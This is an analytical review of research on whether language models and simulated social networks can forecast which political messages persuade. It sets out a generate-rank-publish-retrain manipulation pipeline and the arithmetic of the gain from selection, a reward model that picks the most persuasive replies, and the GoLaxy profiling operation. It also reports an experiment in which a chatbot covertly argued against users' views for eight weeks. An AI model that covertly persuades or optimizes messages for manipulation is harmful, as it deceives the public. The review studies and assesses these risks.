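There is very little evidence on sympathy itself. No published study appears to have scored a model's forecasts for a set of appeals for refugees, disaster victims or one side in a war. Some of the 70 experiments in the archive may have tested such appeals, but an overall correlation doesn't show how well the model predicted those results.

The closest test concerns how people judge an adversary. In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to simulate three foreign-policy experiments. One tested whether people think less of the same proposal when it comes from an adversary. Another tested whether the number of deaths in a military incident affects whether people think the other country acted with hostile intent. The third described the choices in an epidemic in terms of either lives saved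 or lives lost.

The simulations got the direction right in all three experiments when people decided alone. Zhu and colleagues also simulated groups that discussed the question as equals or advised a leader, and got the direction right in five of six comparisons. A correct forecast that people will reject a peace offer because of who made it would be useful to someone trying to turn the public against the offer.

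But these biases are well known, and the human results came out in 2022, before GPT-4o's training ended. The model may have learned the direction of each effect from psychology textbooks. The same problem would arise with an appeal that describes one named child instead of thousands of victims. Nearly every introduction to the psychology of giving mentions that people respond more to the single child, so a model could predict the direction without being able to tell which of ten real appeals would raise the most money. A useful test would compare those ten appeals and measure donations.

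There is almost as little evidence on real political material. Bickley reports that Ashokkumar and colleagues found GPT-4 could help someone pick, from an existing set of social media posts, those most likely to reduce people's intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used real campaign advertisements as a benchmark for how persuasive the models themselves were, but didn't test whether the models could predict which advertisement would work best.

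### From the survey to the field

Field experiments measure what people do when they encounter an intervention in ordinary life. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, had GPT-4 choose between possible outcomes of about 300 published field experiments. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that GPT-4 was right about 78% of the time, but less often for studies about gender or conducted outside Western countries. Because the experiments were already published, some of its answers may have come from its training data.

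*Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues, 2026) looks more closely at two trials that tried to raise COVID-19 vaccination, one in Sweden and one in rural Ghana. Both trials used official records to determine who had been vaccinated. Batistoni and colleagues simulated the participants with GPT-4o and four open-weight models. They trained the open-weight models on related studies, on a pilot sample of one-fifth of the trial, or on both. They then compared the forecasts with results from a separate part of each trial.

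Without the pilot, the forecasts were erratic. In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor (about $20) raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points. The four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. GPT-4o predicted 4.2 points, which was closer to the published result for the whole trial than to the result for the part being forecast, so GPT-4o may have seen the published result in training.

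The models looked much more accurate after training on the pilot. Most of their predicted vaccination rates were about as close to the real ones as sampling error allowed. The table shows how far their predicted effects were from the measured ones, as a root-mean-square error in percentage points.

| Forecast | Sweden | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| Four models trained on the pilot | 2.3–3.0 | 6.1–13.3 |
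| The pilot's own results | 1.7 | 11.9 |
| No effect from any intervention | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Largest error expected from sampling noise alone | 3.5 | 14.3 |

The models did about as well as a forecast of no effect. In Sweden, they mostly repeated the pilot's result, in which the payment had raised vaccination by only 1.6 points. They predicted an increase of between 1.6 and 2.8 points.

This is consistent with Vivalt's finding that models beat the no-effect baseline. The two trials supplied only eight effects, most too small or too noisy to distinguish from zero, so even an excellent forecaster might not have stood out. The models were also older or smaller than Vivalt's. But a campaign that trained a model on one small pilot would be in much the same position as Batistoni and colleagues, and could easily mistake the model's realistic vaccination rates for evidence that it can predict the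 effects of messages.

Political messages face further obstacles that none of these tests measured. In a survey experiment, everyone in the treatment group is shown the message. In ordinary life most people never see it, and those who do soon forget much of it. A rough estimate of its effect on the whole population is

population effect = share who see it × effect on those who see it × share of the effect that lasts

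Suppose message A raises support by 4 points among people who see it, and message B by 2 points. If 5% of the public sees A and 20% sees B, A raises overall support by 0.2 points and B by 0.4. If half of each effect fades before election day, 0.1 and 0.2 points remain. A perfect forecast of the survey experiment would have ranked A first, even though B raises overall support twice as much. To choose correctly, a campaign also needs to forecast how many people will see each message, which is often harder.

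The people who see a message are also not a random sample. An appeal for refugees might raise support by 6 points among unsympathetic people and have no effect on those already sympathetic. If the public is evenly divided, a survey experiment would find an average effect of 3 points. But if nine in ten of those who choose to watch the appeal are already sympathetic, the average effect among viewers would be only 0.6 points.

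Opponents' replies can also change how messages rank. The message that works best alone may rest on a claim that opponents can easily refute, and a forecast of its effect in a survey doesn't account for their reply. Researchers could test this by showing some participants both the message and a rebuttal, but there are many possible replies, and opponents will choose theirs after seeing the message.

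Persson and colleagues note that using models in place of people is even harder when the outcome is long-term. The model's answer has to stand in for a person's immediate reaction, and that reaction has to stand in for what the person will think or do months later. Even a model that predicted immediate reactions perfectly could choose the wrong message if the one with the larger initial effect faded faster.

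## Simulated social networks: can agents reproduce how opinion and sentiment spread?

Social simulations are meant to include what survey experiments leave out, such as who sees a message, how opponents reply and how people influence one another. *S³* (2023), an early example, used about a thousand language-model agents, and later simulators have used up to a million.

Researchers judge these simulations by three standards. The first is whether the agents behave plausibly, arguing, forming groups and following popular accounts roughly as people do. The second is whether the simulation comes close to reproducing a past event, when its builders know the outcome and may have used information from it. The third is whether it comes close to predicting an unseen event using only information available beforehand. A campaign planning for next month needs a forecast, but much of the published evidence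 is about plausibility or reproduction.

### One round of a simulation

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator of X and Reddit that can run up to a million agents. Suppose one agent is Rosa, a nurse in a city whose mayor has just announced that a hospital will close. Before the simulation begins, the program uses her name, self-description and earlier posts to prompt a language model to play her. A database stores who follows whom and every post and like.

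Time advances in three-minute steps. Rosa has an activity probability for each hour of the day, and the program uses the current one to decide at random whether she is online. If she is, a recommendation algorithm fills her feed. On the simulated X, it takes posts from accounts she follows, ranked by likes, and adds posts by strangers that match her interests, favoring recent posts and authors with many followers. The language model reads the feed, writes out some reasoning and picks from 21 actions, such as reposting, commenting, following someone or doing nothing. If Rosa reposts a complaint about the closure, the database records it, and her followers may see it in their feeds at the next step.

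The simulated Reddit ranks posts differently. For a post with more upvotes than downvotes, the score is

score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + (posting time in seconds) / 45,000

Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post needs ten times as many net votes to rank as high as one posted 12.5 hours later. When Yang and colleagues removed the recommendation algorithm from their simulated X, posts spread much less. An outsider's forecast therefore depends on imitating the platform's algorithm as well as its users.

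Yang and colleagues tracked their agents' opinions by giving them a questionnaire every ten steps. Other simulators store an opinion for each agent and have the language model revise it after each day's conversations.

The largest OASIS run had 196 accounts with large followings and a million ordinary agents, each with a 1% chance of acting at any step. It simulated three hours in 60 steps and took up to a week on 24 powerful graphics processors. It took this long even though, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, OASIS does not call the language model for every action. A forecast produced at that speed would arrive after the event. The other simulations below used far fewer agents, often between ten and a thousand.

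### The classical comparison

Researchers modeled the spread of opinion mathematically long before language models existed. A common benchmark is an equation that Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen published in 1990:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − aᵢ) xᵢ(0)

- xᵢ(t) is person i's opinion in round t, here from −1 (strongly against) to +1 (strongly in favor).
- xᵢ(0) is the opinion that person i started with.
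- wᵢⱼ is the share of person i's attention that goes to person j. Each person's shares add up to 1.
- aᵢ is how open person i is to influence, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely).

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla discuss the hospital closure, and each divides their attention equally between the other two. Ben and Carla's opinions average (0.2 − 0.6)/2 = −0.2, so Ana's new opinion is 0.5 × (−0.2) + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.3.

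| Person | Starting opinion | Openness (a) | Average of the other two | Opinion after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.30 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.12 |
| Carla | −0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.49 |

After more rounds, the three opinions settle at about 0.25, −0.07 and −0.53. They never reach a single value because each person keeps being pulled back toward their starting opinion. Carla hardly moves, so she draws the others toward her, and the group's average falls from 0.13 to −0.12.

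The equation runs in a fraction of a second, but it doesn't account for what people say, so a strong argument from Carla has the same effect as a weak one. Language-model agents can respond to the argument itself, which may or may not make their predictions better than the equation's.

### Different models, different publics

The outcome of a simulated debate can depend on which company's model plays the participants, even when the debate looks natural. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, ran the same discussion with six models. Ten agents, with opinions spread evenly from opposition to support, debated subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. After each round, every agent answered six survey questions, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from −1 to 1. In a control version, the agents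 answered the survey repeatedly without hearing from one another.

The table shows how far apart the agents were at the end, measured by standard deviation, which was 0.47 at the start. Four of the no-discussion figures come from adding or subtracting the differences that the paper reports.

| Model | After discussion | Without discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.12 | 0.28 |
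| Claude Opus 5 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.36 | 0.27 |

The Opus 5 agents converged just as much when they couldn't hear each other as when they debated, so their convergence in the debate doesn't show that they persuaded one another. GPT-4.1's agents moved apart when left alone, and discussion kept their opinions from diverging.

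The results differed when Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues gave agents stronger personas, with firm positions for or against subsidies. Without discussion, the agents of all five models tested kept to their assigned side. Only 60% of the Opus 5 agents ended on their original side after discussion, compared with all of the GPT-4.1 agents.

The Friedkin–Johnsen equation described debates between agents run on GPT-4.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 better than the other classical models of opinion change. Gemini's agents instead fitted a pattern in which everyone drifts toward the same point, in this case −0.29, which is mildly against subsidies. A researcher using only Gemini could easily report that debate makes the public a little more skeptical of subsidies.

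The models ranked in nearly the same order on a second issue, the four-day week, so these tendencies seem to come from the models rather than the topic. No people took part in either debate, however, so the study can't show which model is the most realistic. Groups that began neutral also stayed neutral. If that holds more widely, such simulations could track an existing dispute but would miss the start of a new one.

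Yang and colleagues prompted 196 agents to begin with a cautious view on whether a writer should risk everything on a great novel, and the agents became more cautious as they talked. This doesn't contradict the subsidy debate, where agents who disagreed converged, because a group that already agrees can become more extreme through discussion. Yang and colleagues' experiment had no human comparison, so it meets only the standard of plausibility. The same is true of the million-agent run, in which invented news stories prompted more posts than the real stories they imitated.

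### Replaying real events

OASIS comes closer to reproducing real events in its test on 198 rumors that had spread on Twitter. Yang and colleagues gave the agents the profiles, follower links, earlier posts and hourly habits of the users in each rumor's record. The simulated spread differed from the real one by about 30% on a normalized scale. On average, the simulation reached about the right number of people, but its chains of reposts were too short.

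Even the match on size is weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks, because each record covered only 100 to 700 users, whom the researchers had identified from the rumor's actual spread. Someone forecasting when the rumor was first posted would have to find those few hundred people among the platform's millions.

Yang and colleagues also repeated a 2013 experiment by Muchnik, Aral and Taylor in which comments received one early like or dislike at random. After an early like, comments ended up with similar scores from agents and people. After an early dislike, people tended to offset it with likes, while the agents added more dislikes. A campaign that relied on this simulation would overestimate the damage that a few hostile early reactions could do.

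Opinions are harder to reproduce than cascades. *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents* (Composta, Fontana and colleagues, 2026) based its agents' political coalitions, activity and levels of toxic language on Twitter users who had discussed the 2022 Italian election. Each agent began with its coalition's position on civil rights, immigration, nuclear energy and a benefit for people in poverty. Each run had 100 agents and lasted 21 simulated days. At the end of each day, the language model gave every active agent a new opinion on the topics it had discussed, choosing from five labels between "strongly opposed" and "strongly supportive". The researchers applied the Friedkin–Johnsen equation to the same network in parallel.

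In both versions, opinions generally drifted toward neutral. They changed gradually in the equation but in jumps among the agents, partly because five labels can't represent small changes. The two versions differed most clearly on civil rights. The equation predicted that supporters of the Right, who started strongly opposed, would move considerably toward neutral, but the simulated supporters didn't move. Simulated supporters of the Third Pole, a centrist coalition, shifted to full support.

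Composta and colleagues had no measurements of how Italians' opinions changed, so we can't assume the missing shift is an error by the agents. Real supporters of the Right may well have kept their views. The drift to neutral is more suspicious, since it appeared with both language models, both starting networks and both feeds, and an election campaign isn't an obvious time for opposing camps to moderate their views. Composta and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents kept disagreeing only after researchers had explicitly given them a bias toward their existing beliefs.

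They did have real data on who replied to whom. With the smaller language model and a feed that favored popular posts, the median correlation between real and simulated replies within coalitions reached 0.85. But each correlation was calculated from only four data points, one per coalition, so even 0.85 could easily be chance (statistical significance requires about 0.95). About 91% of these correlations fell short of significance, as did 66% of those for replies between coalitions and nearly all of those for toxic language. Composta and colleagues conclude that such simulations are "far from being suited for direct quantitative prediction".

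The simulated posts also varied less in tone than real ones. In *Modeling Event-Conditioned Emotional Expression Response with LLM Agents*, Marigliano, Carragher and Carley (2026) gave agents demographic, psychological and contextual details and had them react to real events. The agents reproduced the broad emotional patterns, including which events divided people and which brought them together, but they expressed too little anger, which is a problem for anyone using agents to anticipate a scandal.

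### Information from the future

Researchers can accidentally give a simulator part of the answer. Suppose Rosa's fellow nurses join the argument about the hospital on its third day and turn it against the mayor. If the simulator has a list of who posted on each day, it will bring in the nurses on day three, and the mood will turn as it did in reality. The result isn't a forecast, because nobody could have had that list in advance.

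Zhang, Ai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Social Simulation in Open-Population Systems* that several earlier simulators used lists of the real participants. Their system, OpenSim, chooses the participants itself. They tested it on Chinese social media discussions and measured the gap between simulated and real attitudes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (lower is better). When they gave OpenSim the real list, the average divergence fell by about a third, from 1.10 to 0.71.

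Without the list, OpenSim's divergence averaged 1.03 over five small language models, compared with 1.58 for the best earlier simulator, which had the list. But OpenSim was still choosing from people who had joined that discussion at some point. When it chose from 15,992 unrelated users instead, it also averaged 1.58. Matching a simulator that had the list is an achievement, although both errors are large. If 60% of people support something, 30% are neutral and 10% are opposed, a simulation that puts these shares at 40%, 40% and 20% has a divergence of only 0.09. A few days on which the simulation put the share holding a common view near zero could account for much of the average. Zhang and colleagues mainly compared OpenSim with other simulators, which doesn't show whether it would beat the no-change baseline.

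OpenSim also received major outside news as it happened. It identified the most common attitude on 64% to 69% of days with that news, depending on the language model, and on 37% to 50% without it. Like ConsumerSim, OpenSim therefore forecasts reactions to news that is already known.

That may be enough for a campaign, because it controls its own announcements. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the real announcement with one that took the opposite side, the simulated attitudes shifted accordingly. This shows that the simulated public responds to messages, but not whether its responses are accurate, because nobody knows how the real public would have reacted to the opposite announcement.

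### Forecasts against held-out data

Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, tested forecasts for individual users. They built digital twins of about 700 Twitter users who discussed COVID-19 and about 500 who discussed the 2020 US election. They used the first 70% of each period to describe each user, including how emotional, stubborn and well connected the user was. They then simulated the remaining 30% without showing the twins any new posts.

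On a scale from −1 to 1, the twins' average error was 0.150 for COVID-19 and 0.121 for the election. The error was 0.329 and 0.352 for the Friedkin–Johnsen equation, and 0.309 and 0.312 for the best of four classical models. This result favors language-model agents over classical equations more strongly than any other here.

However, the "opinion" in this test is the average tone of a user's tweets, so the study forecasts sentiment rather than opinion. Berjawi and colleagues also used information from the test period. They kept only users who were active in both periods, measured the strength of each tie by counting mentions over the whole time, and chose the settings for the twins and the classical models using the test period. The choice of settings can't explain the gap on the election data, though, because the twins' error there was only 0.177 even with their worst setting.

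In two of the four classical models, people influence each other only if their opinions are within a certain distance. If that distance is zero, nobody's opinion ever changes, so both models are identical to the no-change baseline and should have the same error. But the paper reports errors of 0.371 and 0.450 for them on the election data. The twins' error is well below both figures, but at least one of the two models can't have run as described, so the size of the twins' lead is uncertain.

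In *PopSim*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a simulation to forecast how popular posts would be. For each post, up to 1,000 agents react over several rounds. Each agent reads a running summary of the population's behavior instead of all its neighbors' posts, which saves time. A second language model then forecasts the post's popularity from its text and image, the final summary, and the agents' average interest in the post on a scale from 0 to 10. Liu and colleagues trained this model on older posts and tested it on newer ones.

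On a dataset of 305,613 posts, PopSim's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.703 with actual popularity, compared with 0.683 for the best of twelve specialized methods. Its mean squared error was 8.8% lower than the best rival's. This figure is described in the paper's abstract as an average improvement, but on the smaller of the paper's two datasets the squared error was only 0.8% lower. Sahu and colleagues note that simulation-based predictors had not been systematically benchmarked against methods without language models, and PopSim's comparison comes from its own developers.

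PopSim meets the standard of forecasting held-out outcomes, with a modest gain. Adding a basic version of the simulation raised the correlation from 0.637 to 0.671, so the simulation itself contributed. It is less clear that the agents imitated how posts spread. As described earlier, written comments from o3-mini also improved forecasts for Weibo hashtags, without a simulated network. PopSim's agents may help in the same way, by describing who would find a post interesting. Forecasts were best after six rounds, which is some evidence that interaction between the agents helped. With more rounds, the agents' opinions became more extreme and the forecasts got worse.

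Other researchers have begun to build standard tests for forecasts of sentiment. *SURGE* (2026) tracks the tone of posts around real events. A language model labels the tone, and it agreed with human readers on 86.5% of 3,000 posts. The errors largely cancel, leaving an average bias of at most 0.05, so the labels are more reliable for a large group of posts than for a single one.

*SocietyBench* (2026) cuts off the timeline of a real social event, removes identifying details and has models forecast what followed in the news and on social media. The strongest model scored 75.0 out of 100. There were gaps of up to 21.4 points on individual events, so a test on one event is a poor measure of a model. The models forecast directly, without simulating a population, so their forecasts are a useful baseline for simulations to beat.

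Berjawi and colleagues' data predate their language model by years, so the model's training data may have included the outcomes. The ConsumerSim survey of autumn 2026, described earlier, is stronger evidence in this respect because its outcomes could not have been in the model's training data.

### Whether the network adds anything

Researchers simulate a network, instead of questioning each agent separately, mainly because people influence one another. In Berjawi and colleagues' study, hiding the neighbors' posts and opinions raised the twins' errors to 0.255 and 0.195, still lower than those of any classical model. Removing the personal descriptions raised them to 0.380 and 0.299, so most of the twins' advantage came from information about individual users.

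*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (2026) reports a similar result for groups of agents. It replaced the language models with small statistical models of how the agents behaved. When these were fitted to each new question, adding the number and opinions of an agent's neighbors did not clearly improve forecasts of the group. PopSim also gained little from using more than 200 agents, and *Integrating LLM and Diffusion-Based Agents for Social Simulation* (2025) warns that simulating more users does not necessarily improve predictions of who will engage with a post.

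Influence clearly matters in cascades, but a full simulation may take more computation than necessary to capture it. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026), agents decided whether to share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. The researchers measured how a single agent responded in its social context and put the result into a standard theory of cascades. The theory then predicted whether a post would spread through the whole network and how many initial sharers it needed.

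The same shortcut might work for people if researchers could measure their responses as precisely. But the agents' responses changed with the content of the post. If people's responses do too, researchers would have to run a new experiment for every message, which a forecast is meant to avoid.

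## What accurate forecasts add to manipulation

A forecast good enough to replace an experiment would be useful to anyone who chooses messages for a living, and also to anyone who wants to mislead the public. Manipulation hides who is speaking, what they want or what is true, but a manipulator picks a message in much the same way as an advertiser. The worry about forecasting rests on an argument with four steps:

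1. A language model writes a hundred versions of a message at almost no cost.
2. A forecaster ranks them by how far each would move the audience.
3. The sender publishes only the version at the top.
4. The sender records how people reacted and trains the forecaster on the results, which improves the next ranking.

Few people now dispute that models can write the messages. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) cites research in which AI-generated propaganda was as persuasive as propaganda written by people. It is much less certain that models can rank the messages, because GPT-4's predictions correlated highly with the results of survey experiments across many different issues, and a sender needs to rank messages about a single issue.

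How well the feedback works depends on what is being forecast. Clicks and shares come back within minutes, so a forecaster of attention can learn from every post. Changes of mind aren't recorded this way, so the sender has to run an experiment to measure them.

### The gain from choosing the best of 100

Suppose the true effects of 100 messages vary around their average with a standard deviation of s points, and the correlation between the forecasts and the true effects is r. If both follow a bell curve, a message whose forecast is z standard deviations above average will, on average, have a true effect r × s × z points above average. The highest of 100 forecasts is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above average, so

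gain ≈ 2.5 × r × s

compared with picking a message at random. If s is 1 point, a poor forecaster with an r of 0.2 gains half a point and an excellent one with an r of 0.8 gains 2 points.

Writing more messages adds little. The multiplier is about 1.5 for 10 messages, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. A sender with 100 messages would gain more from raising r from 0.2 to 0.4 than from writing another 9,900.

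The best evidence on s comes from *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024), which analyzed 617 video ads that Democratic and other left-leaning campaigns had tested through the company Swayable. More than 500,000 people took part, and each saw either a campaign ad or an unrelated public service announcement. The researchers separated the real variation between ads from sampling error. The last two columns of the table apply the formula to their estimates for vote choice, in percentage points.

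| Elections | Average effect | Spread (s) | Gain if r = 0.2 | Gain if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018, below president | 2.27 | 1.42 | 0.7 | 2.8 |
| 2020, below president | 1.18 | 0.47 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2020, president | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

Even an excellent forecaster would therefore have gained less than a point in the 2020 presidential race, though that gain would have nearly doubled the effect of the average ad.

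A high r may be hard to reach. The researchers' assistants labelled each ad's tone, speaker, emotional appeal and other features that academics and consultants consider important. These labels explained at most about a third of the variation in effects on vote choice (an r of about 0.57), even in the data used to fit the relationship. Which features worked also changed from one election to the next. A language model can learn more from an ad than a few dozen labels record, but a forecaster trained on the last election would still face this inconsistency.

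### What a forecast is worth in test subjects

A live test has an r too, because its results contain sampling error. If m people see each message and then answer a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the correlation between the test results and the true effects is about

r = s / √(s² + 2,500/m)

If s is 1 point, a test needs about 100 people per message to reach an r of 0.2 and about 4,400 to reach an r of 0.8. At the $2.50 per test subject that Hewitt and colleagues use, testing 100 messages would cost $26,000 in the first case and $1.1 million in the second. Real tests can be somewhat cheaper, since adjusting for people's prior opinions removes part of the noise. Still, a forecaster with an r of 0.8 would replace a test that few campaigns could afford.

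It would also be hard to build. Its developer would need accurate measurements of many past messages, and most past tests were far too small to provide them.

### A reward model that picks the replies

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of forecasting as a tool of persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The models tried to persuade them, usually over about seven turns and nine minutes. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their agreement with statements about the issue from 0 to 100. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

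For some conversations, the researchers added a reward model, a version of GPT-4o fine-tuned on 56,283 earlier conversations to forecast how much a reply would change the other person's opinion. At every turn, the persuading model wrote 12 or 20 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one with the highest forecast.

The table compares the gain from this selection with the gains from other changes, in points on the opinion scale.

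| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| Reward model picks replies from open models | 2.32 |
| Reward model picks replies from developers' own chat models | 0.63 |
| Fine-tuning on the most persuasive earlier conversations | 0.26 |
| Prompt that tells the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.59 |
| Personal information about the participant | 0.43 |
| A later version of GPT-4o in place of an earlier one | 3.50 |

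The estimated effect of fine-tuning on successful conversations is too small to distinguish from zero, but forecasting the effect of each reply and choosing among the replies helped. The reward model raised the effect of a Llama model with eight billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, without the safeguards that developers build into their largest systems.

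The gain per choice was small. If the effects of the replies added up, a gain of 2.32 points over seven turns would be about 0.33 points per turn. The multiplier for the best of 12 is about 1.6, which makes r × s about 0.2 for a single reply. A forecaster can make several such choices in a conversation but only one for an ad.

The developers' own models gained less. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models' replies were more alike, which means a smaller s in the formula. They also suspect that their method understates what selection could do, because all the candidate replies at a given turn came from the same prompt. Candidates with different strategies would have given the reward model more variation to select from.

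The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The reward model reduced the share of accurate claims from open models by 2.2 percentage points. Under the prompt about facts and evidence, 62% of the later GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Conversations that combined the most persuasive settings had an average effect of 15.9 points, and 29.7% of the claims in them were inaccurate, compared with 16.0% overall.

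When the researchers told the largest Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the falsehoods themselves don't seem to be what persuaded people. More likely, models persuade by making many factual claims, and they make more mistakes when they make more claims. A sender who chooses messages only for their persuasive effect could therefore spread falsehoods without intending to.

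### Persuasion results from 2026

Newer models persuade better than campaign ads, at least in surveys. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* tested seven models on 19,145 people. Chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college tuition, while a video of a human advocate raised it by 13.5.

The same study found that the prompt about facts and evidence did not help every model, and that it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. A forecaster that learned from the earlier experiments to favor replies full of facts might therefore misjudge messages from another model.

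A forecaster can also predict changes in opinion accurately without predicting what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second experiment, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. But the versions that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 versions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second. The prompt about facts was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for getting signatures.

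So few comparisons can't rule out a moderate relationship. But if the correlation is about 0.05, a forecaster with an r of 0.8 for opinions could have an r of only about 0.04 for signatures, and choosing the best of 100 messages would add almost no signatures. In an exploratory analysis, the conversations changed opinions mainly among people who had not supported the petition and produced signatures mainly among those who had, which may explain the weak correlation. A manipulator who wants people to protest needs a different forecast from one who wants to change opponents' minds.

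### Synthetic voters in the 2026 campaigns

Campaigns already test messages widely. Swayable's *Six Insights for Building Winning Campaigns in 2026* reports that the company ran tests in 2025 for the overwhelming majority of congressional campaigns in battleground districts. Synthetic voters are a cheaper substitute that campaigns could use more often, but nobody seems to have published a count of the campaigns that used them in 2026.

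*Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (Porter, 2026) describes a temptation for campaign staff. The morning after a debate, a manager can ask a model what undecided voters now think and within minutes get a convincing answer that no voter gave. Porter considers plausible answers more dangerous than absurd ones, because a campaign would notice the absurd ones. Simulated replies may also be too friendly. Jung and An cite a study in which simulated customers voiced half as much resistance as real people who had decided not to buy.

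In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters*, Karpas (2026) interviewed Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab about *Fake Plastic Voters*, his team's study of when parties can use AI-simulated focus groups. *Fake Plastic Voters* advises parties against using simulated groups to learn how people understand politics. Real focus groups reveal hesitation and embarrassment that simulations miss, and models reproduce average people better than the unusual people who change others' minds.

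Novelli's advice on using simulations to decide what a party should do depends on the stakes and how closely the simulation matches real voters. He accepts synthetic groups for internal brainstorming but not for deciding whether to join an alliance. He prefers statistically realistic simulated populations to copies of particular people, which may be more accurate but raise legal problems.

By this standard, choosing between drafts of a social media post is one of the safer uses, since a bad choice does little harm and the party can reverse it. But it is also the use a manipulator needs, because a sender who publishes hundreds of posts can tolerate many wrong forecasts as long as the choices are better than chance on average.

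Other campaign tools collect the feedback that a forecaster would need. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) describes bots that imitate candidates in text conversations with thousands of voters at once. The bots gather information on what each voter wants and use it to shape later messages. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), campaigns use AI texting mainly to hear from more voters, and sometimes to persuade them. These conversations show what voters say they care about, but a campaign won't know which messages changed anyone's mind unless it randomizes them.

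### Influence operations that profile their audience

The best-documented covert case is GoLaxy, a Beijing technology company with ties to the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences. *The GoLaxy Documents*, an archive from the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security, contains papers on how the company collects data, builds detailed profiles and spreads AI-generated propaganda. According to The Record, GoLaxy scrapes millions of data points from social platforms to build psychological profiles, then uses generative AI to tailor messages to those profiles.

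According to Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025), the documents include profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American political figures and thought leaders. GoLaxy allegedly used invented personas that could adapt their messages to particular audiences, both before Taiwan's 2024 election and against critics of Hong Kong's national security law. Axios could not independently verify the documents.

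Accounts differ on how far the operations reached. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a report on companies that do such work for the Chinese Communist Party, cites reporting that the documents showed extensive operations targeting Western social media. An essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025) concludes that GoLaxy's active operations appeared confined to the Indo-Pacific and that the American profiles suggested plans to expand. The company said it had not collected data targeting US officials.

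These accounts are evidence of profiling and adapting messages, but they report no forecast scored against what the audience later did and no measured effect on opinion. Profiling may also add less than it appears to, since personal information raised persuasion by less than half a point in the British experiments. Of the four steps in the argument, GoLaxy seems to have had the message writing and possibly the feedback, but nobody has shown that it had an accurate ranking.

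### Why the gain may stay small

Even if the selection formula is right, accurate forecasts may add little, because campaigns and advertisers can already run live tests. A forecaster helps only to the extent that its ranking improves on the one they would have had anyway. If a campaign's tests have an r of 0.5 and a forecaster's r is 0.6, switching to the forecaster gains a quarter of a point when s is 1.

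Whatever the gain, it applies only to people who see the message, and it fades. In the British experiments, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. If a better choice of message adds 2 points, 10% of the public sees it and 40% of the effect lasts, public opinion moves by

2 × 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.08 points

In an electorate of 5 million, that is 4,000 people, enough to decide only a very close election.

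Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured how much reach matters with a chatbot that 3,160 American voters used in daily life. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's position on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no version of the question, the effect was 1 percentage point for the quiet persuasion and 21 for the open conversation.

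Two-fifths of the stealth group never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to make it more likely to come up. The stealth group was also more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to recommend it.

In the experiment, the researchers also replayed each person's earlier conversations to predict how many openings the chatbot would find. The third of users with the most predicted openings did go on to have 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the third with the fewest, but their opinions moved no more, probably because the mentions were too brief to have much effect. The sentences about basic income came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the openly persuasive chat.

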